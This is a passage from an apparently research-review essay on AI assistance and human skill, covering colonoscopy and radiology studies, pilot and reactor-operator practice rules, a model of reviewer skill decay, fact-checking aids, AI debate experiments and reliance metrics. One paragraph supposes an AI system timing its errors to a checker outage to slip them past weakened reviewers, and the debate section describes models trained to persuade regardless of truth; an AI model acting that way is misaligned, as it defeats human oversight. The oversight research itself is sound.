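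Like the month-long study of news judgements, the Norwegian trial had no group that worked without AI throughout. This matters most for the less experienced doctors, for whom the last phase came on average 17 months after the first. If doctors at that stage normally improve, an unchanged score could mean that the AI kept them from improving. If they have usually stopped improving by then, as some earlier research suggests, it means the AI neither helped nor harmed them.

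Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline over a longer period. They followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy units. The analysis covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 examinations, half of which used AI. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve, and the others stayed level.

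Here too, three years of ordinary experience could explain the improvement. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and that the team included developers of the AI system. (The editorial also wrongly describes the Polish drop as greatest among less experienced endoscopists.)

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers in the examinations without AI and only 16 in those with it. They suspect that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed.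 That explanation is plausible, but it weakens their main result. If sicker patients tended to have examinations without AI, the good unaided detection rates may partly reflect the patients rather than the doctors' skill.

### Learning the job with AI

Trainees don't yet have the skill, so the question for them is whether AI helps or hinders learning it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers looked at the first 1,000 examinations each doctor did without AI after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to miss (12.5% against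 7.1%).

Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the trainees learned from the frequent alerts, including the false ones, to examine the bowel more thoroughly. The AI-trained doctors did take about a minute longer per examination, although examination times were missing for 38% of patients.

The published interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, makes the result look more certain than it is. It reflects variation among the 6,000 patients but not among the six doctors who examined them. If detection rates among identically trained doctors had a standard deviation of 5 points, the averages of two groups of three would typically differ by about 4 points by chance. The study was also retrospective, and the trainees had several mentors, so better teaching could explain the gap. The study shows that people who train with AI can still become good without it, but it provides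 little evidence that AI made them better.

Stronger evidence is still missing. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 analysis of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, confirms that AI helps these doctors detect more adenomas while they use it. It identifies the effect on their later performance without AI as the priority for future research.

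Studies of radiology trainees have also tended to measure how much AI helps while it is in use. In *AI-Assisted X-ray Fracture Detection in Residency Training*, four trainees detected 77% of fractures with AI and 58% without, while their false-alarm rate barely changed. The 19-point difference resembles a Tool-Removal Cost and doesn't show what the trainees learned. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, similarly had eight trainees assess 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on request and with AI built into their usual software.

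Two small studies come closer to measuring learning. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes an experiment in which 12 trainees learned to read breast ultrasound scans. Those who studied alone scored 38, those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52, and those with an expert teacher scored 54. The advantage from the software counts as learning only if the trainees took the test without it. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 people worked through 3,000 practice cases. Their unaided accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%, then reached 75.8% with AI. A fair test of AI as a teacher would have to compare it with this sort of practice.

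The kind of help probably matters too. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a randomised trial in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and did especially badly at diagnosing errors in code. A coding assistant can do the whole task, whereas the colonoscopy system only points to a spot and leaves the trainee to decide what it is.

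### How pilots and reactor operators stay in practice

People can lose a skill if they don't use it for long enough. Lenharo describes a group of accountants who had worked with an automated system, not an AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer than medicine. A 2014 simulator study by Casner and others, cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), found that pilots who relied on automation retained their hand-flying skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flying requires. A broader review of skill loss similarly found that unused skills that were cognitive or required accuracy faded faster than physical ones. Judging a scan or a health claim is mostly cognitive, so it may be among the skills that fade faster.

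Long experience may protect against losing skills less than one would expect. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a landing approach by hand. Pilots who often fly by hand may have been better at it to begin with, so the study doesn't prove that practice made the difference.

US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying, and could not easily find out how often they did it.

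The US rules for nuclear reactor operators are stricter. To keep an active licence, an operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. All operators take an operating test every year. They also practise certain abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary, because these may never occur in their ordinary work.

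Organisations that use AI to check things could copy this. Gan and Gan propose a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests on cases with known answers, and supervision for reviewers who fall below the minimum. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend something similar for hospitals, including separate records of how well doctors perform with and without AI. But the reactor rules don't show how much practice would be enough, because they specify hours and tests for a different job. Gan and Gan argue that the minimum should depend on the share of errors an organisation needs its reviewers to catch.

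### When a better checker leaves weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan also offer a mathematical model of how this skill grows and fades. In the model, people and an automated checker look for errors together, but the checker sometimes fails and leaves the people to manage alone. Their skill changes like this:

next period's skill = surviving share × current skill + gains from practice and training

In the main example, people keep 85% of their skill each period. To stay at a skill level of 2, they would need to gain 0.3 per period to replace the 15% they lose.

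The model measures skill in units of *d′* squared, where *d′* is the measure of discernment from signal detection theory. If people and the checker provide independent evidence, their contributions add up:

*d′*² = untrained ability + trained human skill + checker's contribution

Extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty of it. This example uses Gan and Gan's values for untrained ability (0.25) and false alarms (5%), with training raising human skill from 1 to 2. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25, the share of errors caught rises from about 59% to 68%. With a strong checker that contributes 16, the share rises only from 99.4% to 99.6%, so an organisation with the strong checker has much less reason to pay for the training.

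Gan and Gan work out how much practice and training an organisation would choose if it bore the full cost of missed errors and correctly foresaw the loss of skill. The results below use values they chose for illustration, not measurements.

| Checker | Human skill kept | Errors caught with checker | Caught when checker first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
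| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Nobody in this example is careless, and the long-run figures support relying on an assistant that is nearly always available. Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. During failures, however, the first misses 41.3% and the second misses 23.0%. An average is also a poor guide if the errors come from an AI system that is trying to get them past its reviewers. Such a system could wait for the checker to fail, when reviewers used to the strong checker would miss 78.5% of errors.

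The organisation could instead require reviewers to have enough skill to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. With the strong checker, this would raise its total costs by about 15%. Retraining reviewers after a failure would come too late for the first decisions. If skill falls by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to help, reviewers need to start with about 1.37 times the skill the task requires (1 ÷ 0.9³).

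In the model, a better checker always reduces the value of human skill when the permitted false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%, or when untrained people with the checker would catch at least half of the errors. When the checker is weak and the limit on false alarms is stricter, improving the checker can make human skill more valuable. The model leaves out deference, which may matter more in practice than the slow decay of skill. Gan and Gan call the Polish study the closest observation to what they describe, but acknowledge that it doesn't isolate the cause. The doctors in that study also continued to do many examinations without AI, so their results provide little evidence about skill that fades from lack of practice.

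### Introducing the tool in stages

To test the model, Gan and Gan propose a *stepped-wedge* design, in which an organisation gives the checker to its teams one after another, in random order. Researchers would measure everyone's unaided skill at the start and at intervals afterwards, using new cases with known or planted errors, and record how much unaided checking and training each team does. The design would suit endoscopists, paid fact-checking raters or any other group that repeats a task with checkable answers.

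Teams still waiting for the tool show what would have happened without it. Suppose both groups average 76% unaided in the autumn, and by spring the teams with the tool score 70% unaided and the waiting teams 74%. Two points of the six-point drop would be due to something that affected everyone, and the other four could be due to the tool. The Polish study couldn't make this comparison because all four centres introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. If two centres had waited until the summer, their results would have shown how much detection fell when the screening programme stopped.

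Researchers could also give extra training to randomly chosen teams. If the training prevented the decline, lost practice would be the likely cause. If unaided skill did not decline even though people practised less, the model's assumption about how fast skill fades in that task would be wrong.

Researchers would need to pool results from many people or test them repeatedly, because a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases estimates *d′*² with a standard error of about 0.8, and the reviewers with the medium checker would lose only 0.37 in a period without practice. The comparison also ends when the last team gets the tool, so the design is better at detecting changes over months than the kind of loss the accountants suffered over a decade.

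## Do fact-checking aids and AI debates improve the evaluators themselves?

AI developers pay people to judge their systems' answers. Researchers have tried to help these evaluators mainly with assistants that look up evidence about a claim and with debates in which two AIs argue for opposite answers. Both can make people more accurate while they have the help. In a Google DeepMind study, raters' unassisted accuracy also rose over time, but the data can't establish whether the assistant contributed. Studies of debate have rarely examined whether the judges improve.

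### Evidence or a verdict?

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to users. The majority view of three trained fact-checkers served as the ground truth for each sentence. Ordinary raters, who could search the web but had no AI assistant, were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker that ran its own searches.

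The AI fact-checker was much less accurate when its confidence was low. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement between runs as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. It therefore makes sense to accept the AI's verdict on the other sentences and have people check these 280. The researchers then tested what to show them.

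They split the raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. The last group saw a short AI debate, with one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. The table shows three of the groups' scores on the 280 hard sentences.

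| What raters saw | All hard sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures. Jain and colleagues also give the unaided score as 69.3%, but their statistical appendix gives 67.3%, and only that figure fits the scores in the other two columns. The gain from quotations was therefore probably 6 points rather than 4.

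Showing raters search results and quotations was the only help that significantly improved accuracy on these sentences. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they gained about 15 points where the AI was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. The AI was wrong on nearly 40% of the hard sentences, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. The losses clearly show overreliance. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also caused overreliance.

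Raters who saw only quotations had to work out for themselves what the evidence implied. They could also use a relevant web page even if the AI had misread it. In a further experiment, overreliance persisted even though raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did worse than unaided raters where the AI was wrong.

The verdict would look better on easier material. If each display had the same effects on sentences where the AI is right 90% of the time, showing the reasoning and verdict would raise average accuracy by about 12 points, and showing only quotations would raise it by about 7. A company that looked only at average assisted accuracy would choose the verdict, even though it leaves raters worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

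### The raters come back

Jain and colleagues later invited the whole pool back to judge all 1,918 sentences again. They ran four experiments, with about 470 people in each. People worked unaided in the first, saw search results and quotations in the second, and saw the full output in the other two, with the AI's confidence included in only one of them.

Unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the hard sentences, unaided accuracy was now 74.1%, slightly higher than people with quotations had scored before. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. People who saw the full output with the AI's confidence scored 70.0% on the hard sentences, significantly worse than people who saw nothing from the AI.

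Jain and colleagues conclude that the raters had improved with practice and no longer needed the assistant. That is plausible and would explain why the same AI output became less useful. But we can't attribute the rise in scores to the assistance, because the raters had practised in many different ways. Some had judged sentences alone, while others had seen one of the nine forms of AI help. The researchers had also opened a further experiment with quotations to everyone, and they mention that some of the raters' experience came from other teams' fact-checking tasks. Raters could also take part in more than one of the later experiments. The published results don't separate the later scores by raters' earlier experience.

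The average gain among returning raters doesn't show whether practising with the AI helped more or less than practising alone. If half of them had practised alone and improved by 12 points, and the other half had practised with the AI and improved by 3, the average gain would be 7.5 points, almost exactly what the researchers found. It would be the same if the two groups' gains were swapped.

The researchers may still have the data for a better comparison. Each of the original ten groups had a different kind of practice, so the researchers could compare the groups' later unaided scores. The group that had worked unaided would serve as the active-practice group, and each difference from it would estimate an Epistemic Transfer Effect. A rough calculation suggests that if about 40 people from each group came back, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of 7 points or more. The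 raters' other experience in the meantime would also make the results harder to interpret.

Practice may not have caused the rise, because better raters may have been more likely to return. If half of the original raters averaged 82.7% and the other half 67.5%, the overall score would be 75.1%. If only the better half returned, the later score would be 82.7% even though no one had improved. The real selection effect was surely weaker, but it could explain part of the rise.

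People may also have worked more carefully in the later wave, when they judged about 13 sentences an hour, down from about 25 in the first experiment. Most of the later raters had AI output to read, which slows people down, so unaided raters may have slowed much less. Still, some of the apparent gain in skill could come from extra time spent on each sentence.

Several people rated each sentence, and the majority was right on 85.8% of sentences in the later wave. For the earlier wave, Jain and colleagues report 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another. If 84.7% is correct, the majority barely improved, and individual raters may mainly have been making fewer careless mistakes. However, the earlier majorities drew on more ratings per sentence, which would hide some improvement.

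Memory of old verdicts can't explain much, because someone who judged 42 sentences in the first experiment and 28 in the later wave would, on average, have seen fewer than one sentence in both.

Changes in the raters also complicate the study's main result. Jain and colleagues report 91.3% accuracy when people judged the hard sentences with quotations and the AI judged the rest, compared with 89.3% when people judged the hard sentences unaided. But the unaided ratings came from the first experiment, and the assisted ones from a later experiment open to people who had already practised. When the researchers collected both kinds of rating together in the final wave, the figures were 90.5% and 90.3%. Quotations did help in the earlier ten-group comparison, so the benefit was probably real at that stage. But the researchers acknowledge that some of the two-point advantage may come from the raters'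 experience.

### How AI debates work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable AIs argue for different answers, and a person who doesn't know the answer decides between them. If one AI makes a false claim or leaves out something important, the other has a reason to point it out. The proposal depends on lies being easier to refute than to defend.

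Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question the AI. The researchers assign the answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. Consultancy represents a bad outcome of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a model has learned to sound convincing whether or not it is right.

Early work with human judges used long stories from the QuALITY collection. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, many from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the figures were 78% and 80%, not a significant difference.

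Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the version that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

Because the judges never saw the stories, these scores can't show whether anyone would judge better once the debates were gone.

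### Changing minds about supersonic flight

Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a set of experiments without a hidden text (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, October 2026). They wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether humans had built aircraft that could fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false, and rated their confidence.

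One such pair concerned US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned the flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then concluded that the flights weren't viable. Participants read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one statement, and then chose again.

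Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human judgements, but the main result comes from the 92 people in the debate group, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (*p* = .028). Accuracy among the 80 people in the consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The changes of mind are more informative than the averages. After the debate, 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong switched to the right statement, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. If the debate had merely unsettled people, similar shares of both groups should have switched. After consultancy, the shares were similar: 16 of the 39 people who started out wrong switched, as did 18 of the 41 who started out right.

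The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of the debate, because the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. In two other experiments in the study, people also judged a statement before and after reading a debate, and then discussed it with other people or with AIs. Across all three groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5% before the debate to 58.6% after it, before any discussion. This gain of about 10 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but people were still wrong about two times in five.

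Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate, while debate raised it from 58% to 68%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar difference in calibration. Judges' Brier scores, where lower is better, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so judges went from slightly worse than that to slightly better after debate, and ended up considerably worse after consultancy.

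Debate doesn't always help. In the DeepMind study, people who saw two opposing outputs scored 64.9% on the hard sentences, slightly below the unaided group, though the difference wasn't significant. The AI hadn't been trained to argue both sides, and raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest display. Jain and colleagues suspect that some raters ignored the text.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a more specific explanation, although they tested only AI judges. Adding a critic to challenge a proposed answer helped in three of five debater-judge pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Removing rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single good critique provided most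 of the benefit.

A debate may give people objections they wouldn't have thought of, but they still have to check them. The habit of checking could outlast the debate. For example, a man judging a claim about a sports drink might read a critic's point that the trial included only athletes, and start asking who took part in other trials. To find out whether he does, researchers would need to give him new claims without a critic.

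### A related question in the same session

Carro and colleagues did run one test on a question other than the one debated. They asked 89 people to choose between two statements, had them read a debate about that pair, and then asked about another pair on the same general topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first pair and 58.4% on the second. In their introduction, the researchers write that the debate's benefit carries over to related subtopics.

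The data don't establish this. People judged different statements before and after the debate, so the later ones may have been easier. The researchers therefore compared the final score with the 50% expected from guessing. After correction for the number of tests in the study, the result was *p* = 1.0. Even without the correction, guessing would produce a score at least that far from 50% about one time in seven. The 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%, which is consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

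Carro and colleagues argue for transfer partly because people scored about the same on the related question (58.4%) as others did on the debated question (57.6%). But the interval for that difference runs from about −15 to +13 percentage points, which is far too wide to treat the two scores as equivalent.

A significant result would still have been hard to interpret as better judgement. The researchers wrote the questions so that someone with the right general belief would tend to choose the right specific statement, and they told the debaters to argue in line with the general belief on their side. After the debate about US policy, the new question might concern an accident in 2000. The true statement was that it involved a commercial flight and disrupted the supersonic market, while the false one was that it involved a test flight and showed that such aircraft couldn't be developed. If the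 debate had convinced someone that supersonic airliners existed, they could work out the answer without being any better at weighing evidence.

The scores could also have a simpler explanation. People may have stopped trusting a false belief without having anything to put in its place, and so guessed, which would make them right about half the time. Nearly all of the change came from people who started with the wrong general belief, whose scores rose from 31% to 48%. The scores of those who started with the right belief went from 73% to 71%.

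If correcting one false belief also corrects others that depend on it, that is valuable, but in Trattner's terms it is a corrected belief and its consequences, not lasting skill on new items. The test also came in the same session as the debate. A test of judgement would have people read debates about several topics, wait a week or two, and then judge claims about topics that none of the debates covered.

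### Do debate judges improve with practice?

The earlier debate studies come closer to answering this question, because the same people judged many debates over several months. Neither study reports whether the judges got better.

The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues had good conditions for learning. Nineteen people took part in 413 debates and consultancies between February and August 2023, most of them as both debaters and judges. Judges saw the right answer after every session, and the group met regularly to discuss sessions that had gone wrong. Some advice from those meetings would be useful almost anywhere, such as pressing for evidence against an answer and putting the opposite account to the person defending it. Other advice worked only on the AI of the time, such as asking GPT-4 to summarize the whole story because it might reveal the right answer while arguing for the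 wrong one.

The researchers adjusted for differences in skill between judges, but not for improvement over time. This could also bias their main comparison, in either direction. They introduced consultancy only in June and AI debaters only in July, so when the regular meetings began, the participants were experienced with human debates but still learning how to handle consultants and AIs. Some of debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy may therefore come from the judges' greater practice with debates. But the consultancies came later, when judges may have become better at questioning people in general, which would make debate's advantage look too small.

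Khan and colleagues did not measure learning, and they gave judges no feedback after the initial training, "to reduce learning effects". Their 21 judges made about 3,300 judgements in seven preliminary batches and the main test, or roughly 150 each. Accuracy in debates where the judge only read the transcript stayed between 86% and 92% across batches. But the questions changed every time, and the researchers also kept changing the models, instructions and argument length, so judges could have improved while the wrong side became more persuasive, or they could have stayed the same.

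The researchers had also chosen the 21 judges from a group of 30, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers. Such selection can raise a group's average even if no individual's judgment improves.

Seeing the right answers doesn't guarantee quick improvement. Bowman and colleagues' participants answered 100 questions with a chatbot and saw the correct answer after each one, but were barely more accurate in the second half than in the first. To test whether debate judges improve, researchers could reserve a fixed set of debates and show each one to some judges early in the study and to others late. Since the questions and arguments would be identical, higher scores late in the study would have to come from a change in the judges. To test whether the judges had also become better at judging without a debate, researchers would need a separate set of claims that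 people can assess from the evidence alone.

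## How can one tell whether an assisted judge judged or copied?

Someone who copies every verdict from an accurate assistant can score as well as someone who uses it carefully. To tell them apart, researchers need to know at least which of the assistant's verdicts were wrong and how each person responded to them.

### Two judges with the same score

Anna and Ben each judge the same 100 claims as true or false, with an assistant that is right about 80 of them. Both get 80 right.

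| | Assistant right (80 claims) | Assistant wrong (20 claims) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Ben | 88% | 48% | 80% |
| Someone who always copies | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Anna caught only 4 of the assistant's 20 errors, while Ben caught nearly 10. But Ben also wrongly rejected nearly 10 correct verdicts, compared with Anna's 4. If their job is to find the assistant's mistakes, Ben is much more useful, but total accuracy doesn't show this.

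Different amounts of copying would produce exactly these scores. Suppose that Anna and Ben are equally good judges who would each get 80% right alone, whether or not the assistant is right about a claim. Anna copies three verdicts in four without thinking about the claim, and Ben copies two in five. For someone who copies a share *c* of verdicts and judges the rest with accuracy *a*:

accuracy when the assistant is right = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

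accuracy when the assistant is wrong = (1 − *c*)*a*

The difference between the two is *c*, which is 95 − 20 = 75% for Anna and 88 − 48 = 40% for Ben.

Real data need a correction for difficulty, because claims that mislead an assistant are often hard for people too. In the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, even raters who saw nothing from the AI did about 10 points better on the hard sentences where its verdict was right than on those where it was wrong. For raters who saw its reasoning and verdict, the gap was about 41 points. With the correction, the formula suggests that these raters copied about 35% of verdicts. This is an average, so every rater may have copied about a third of the time, or a third of the raters may have copied everything.

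Someone who always copied the assistant would match its accuracy on the same items, so comparing people with this *copying baseline* requires knowing that accuracy. The result is easy to misread. People who do some checking can still score below the baseline, as Recchia and colleagues' participants did despite catching more than a third of their model's errors. People can also beat it by answering the questions they know and copying the rest, as Bowman and colleagues' participants may have done.

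### Did they change their minds when they should have?

Even splitting a judge's accuracy by whether the advice was right can't separate copying from independent agreement. If Anna and the assistant both call a claim true, she may have copied or reached the same verdict herself. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people chose the manoeuvre an automated aid recommended on 75.3% of trials when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that people weren't following the aid blindly. That may be true, but people who ignored the aid and chose well on their own would also have agreed with it more often when it was right.

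Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer once before they see the advice and once after. They leave out the items where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two rates from the others:

correctly changed = wrong first answers changed to follow right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

correctly kept = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

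The paper calls these *relative AI reliance* and *relative self-reliance*. Without advice, Anna would have been wrong about 16 of the 80 claims the assistant got right, and right about 16 of the 20 it got wrong. With advice, she corrected 12 of those 16 wrong answers (75%) but kept only 4 of the 16 right ones (25%). Ben's rates are 40% and 60%.

Neither Anna nor Ben can tell good advice from bad. When they disagree with the assistant, Anna switches 75% of the time and Ben 40%, whether the assistant is right or wrong. Someone who corrected as many mistakes as Anna and resisted bad advice as often as Ben would score about 86%. A simple measure of the ability to tell good advice from bad is the rate of switching when the advice is right minus the rate when it is wrong. It is zero for people who always copy, never change their minds or switch at random.

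Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right about 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right about half of those people saw. People switched to the AI's answer on 30% of the items where they were wrong and it was right, and on 28% of those where they were right and it was wrong. They seem to have mostly stuck to their first answers, with hardly any ability to tell when the AI was right. The researchers, however, take the 72% of right answers that people kept despite wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice.

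Another group also saw which words had influenced the AI's prediction. They switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time. This hints that the highlighted words helped people tell right advice from wrong, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors.

Researchers need to measure both how often people correctly change their answers and how often they correctly keep them, because help can raise one rate while lowering the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people shown example-based explanations correctly changed more answers than people shown feature-based ones, but correctly kept fewer answers than people given no explanation. The examples apparently made people more willing to accept advice, whether it was good or bad.

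A combined score can hide whether people judged the AI's advice or copied it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations added 2 to 4 percentage points to the share of trials on which people relied on the AI appropriately. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

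The rates are also computed from far fewer items than the total score. If an assistant judges 90 of 100 claims correctly and a person alone would judge 80 correctly, the person would give a right first answer and then receive wrong advice on only about 8 claims. Keeping one more or one fewer of those right answers would change the person's rate by 12 or 13 percentage points.

Recording a first answer may also change how people treat the advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had people decide whether two photographs showed the same man, with an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, the AI's verdict appeared either alongside the photographs or only if it contradicted the person's first answer. People were less likely to follow advice that contradicted an answer they had already given. They accepted wrong advice less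 often but also rejected right advice more often, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. Perhaps people defend an answer once they have given it. Advice that appears only when it disagrees may also feel like criticism, which wouldn't happen in a study that always shows the advice.

A study that asks people for their own answer before showing them the assistant's could underestimate how much they copy in ordinary use, where they often see the assistant's verdict first. Researchers can avoid this by having a separate, randomly chosen group judge the same claims without the assistant. They can then estimate how many answers the advice changed on average, but not which individual answers it changed.

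### Wrong advice on purpose

Researchers can wait for an assistant to make mistakes or plant mistakes themselves. Natural mistakes are realistic, but they tend to fall on hard items. If researchers randomly give some people right advice and others wrong advice on the same item, the item's difficulty can't explain a difference in their responses. Trattner recommends varying the advice this way on tasks where a mistake does no harm, and reporting responses to right and wrong advice separately.

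Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, which had secret instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting one, each with a short explanation. The advice was wrong about half the time.

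| Share of puzzles solved | No AI | Right advice available | Wrong advice available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Trattner takes the 25-point gain and the 15-point loss from Study 1. In that experiment, people who could use the AI were also more confident than those who couldn't (77% against 65%). Among those who could use it, people who happened to get wrong advice more often weren't significantly less confident.

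When people opened the chat and got a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time, but that figure overstates how often the AI misled them. They opened the chat on 53% of the puzzles with wrong advice, so they gave its wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles, yet their accuracy fell by only 14 points. So only about a third of these wrong answers seem to have replaced a right one. The rest don't count as overreliance, because people would probably have been wrong anyway, quite possibly with the same tempting answer.

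Study 3 added a small payment for each right answer and told people immediately whether they had been right. People who opened the chat then rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. Shaw and Nave interpret this as closer monitoring of the AI. However, the rewarded group also did much better on the one puzzle each person attempted without AI. Relative to those unaided scores, wrong advice led people to miss about 29% of the puzzles they would have solved in the group with rewards and feedback, and about 28% in the group without. Right advice led them to solve 47% and 45%, respectively, of the puzzles they would have got wrong.

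So rewards and feedback may have made people better at the puzzles without changing how much the advice influenced them. The calculation is rough because each person solved only one puzzle unaided, but it shows why people who reject wrong advice more often aren't necessarily checking it more carefully.

In all three rows, right advice corrected a larger share of answers than wrong advice spoiled. People may have recognised good explanations, but they could also choose when to open the chat. If they mostly opened it for puzzles they couldn't solve, they had fewer right answers for wrong advice to spoil.

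### What follows from choosing a model that is usually wrong?

In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose Step 3.5 Flash as the assistant because it almost always got these questions wrong.

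In one experiment, "I don't know" responses fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it. In three later experiments, accuracy among people with no money at stake fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives both pairs of figures but omits that they come from different experiments. In the experiment that also measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

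Choosing such a model makes overreliance easy to see. People with the AI answered more questions than the group without it but got about two-thirds fewer right, so at least some of them must have given up answers they would have got right alone.

The same choice limits what else the results can show. Someone who always copied the AI would have scored close to zero, so the fall to 9% is weak evidence of how AI affects accuracy in ordinary use. Newer models that the researchers tried were often right on five of the six questions. Because people got almost no right advice, the experiments can't measure whether they could tell right advice from wrong, and someone who rejected all of it would have looked like an excellent judge.

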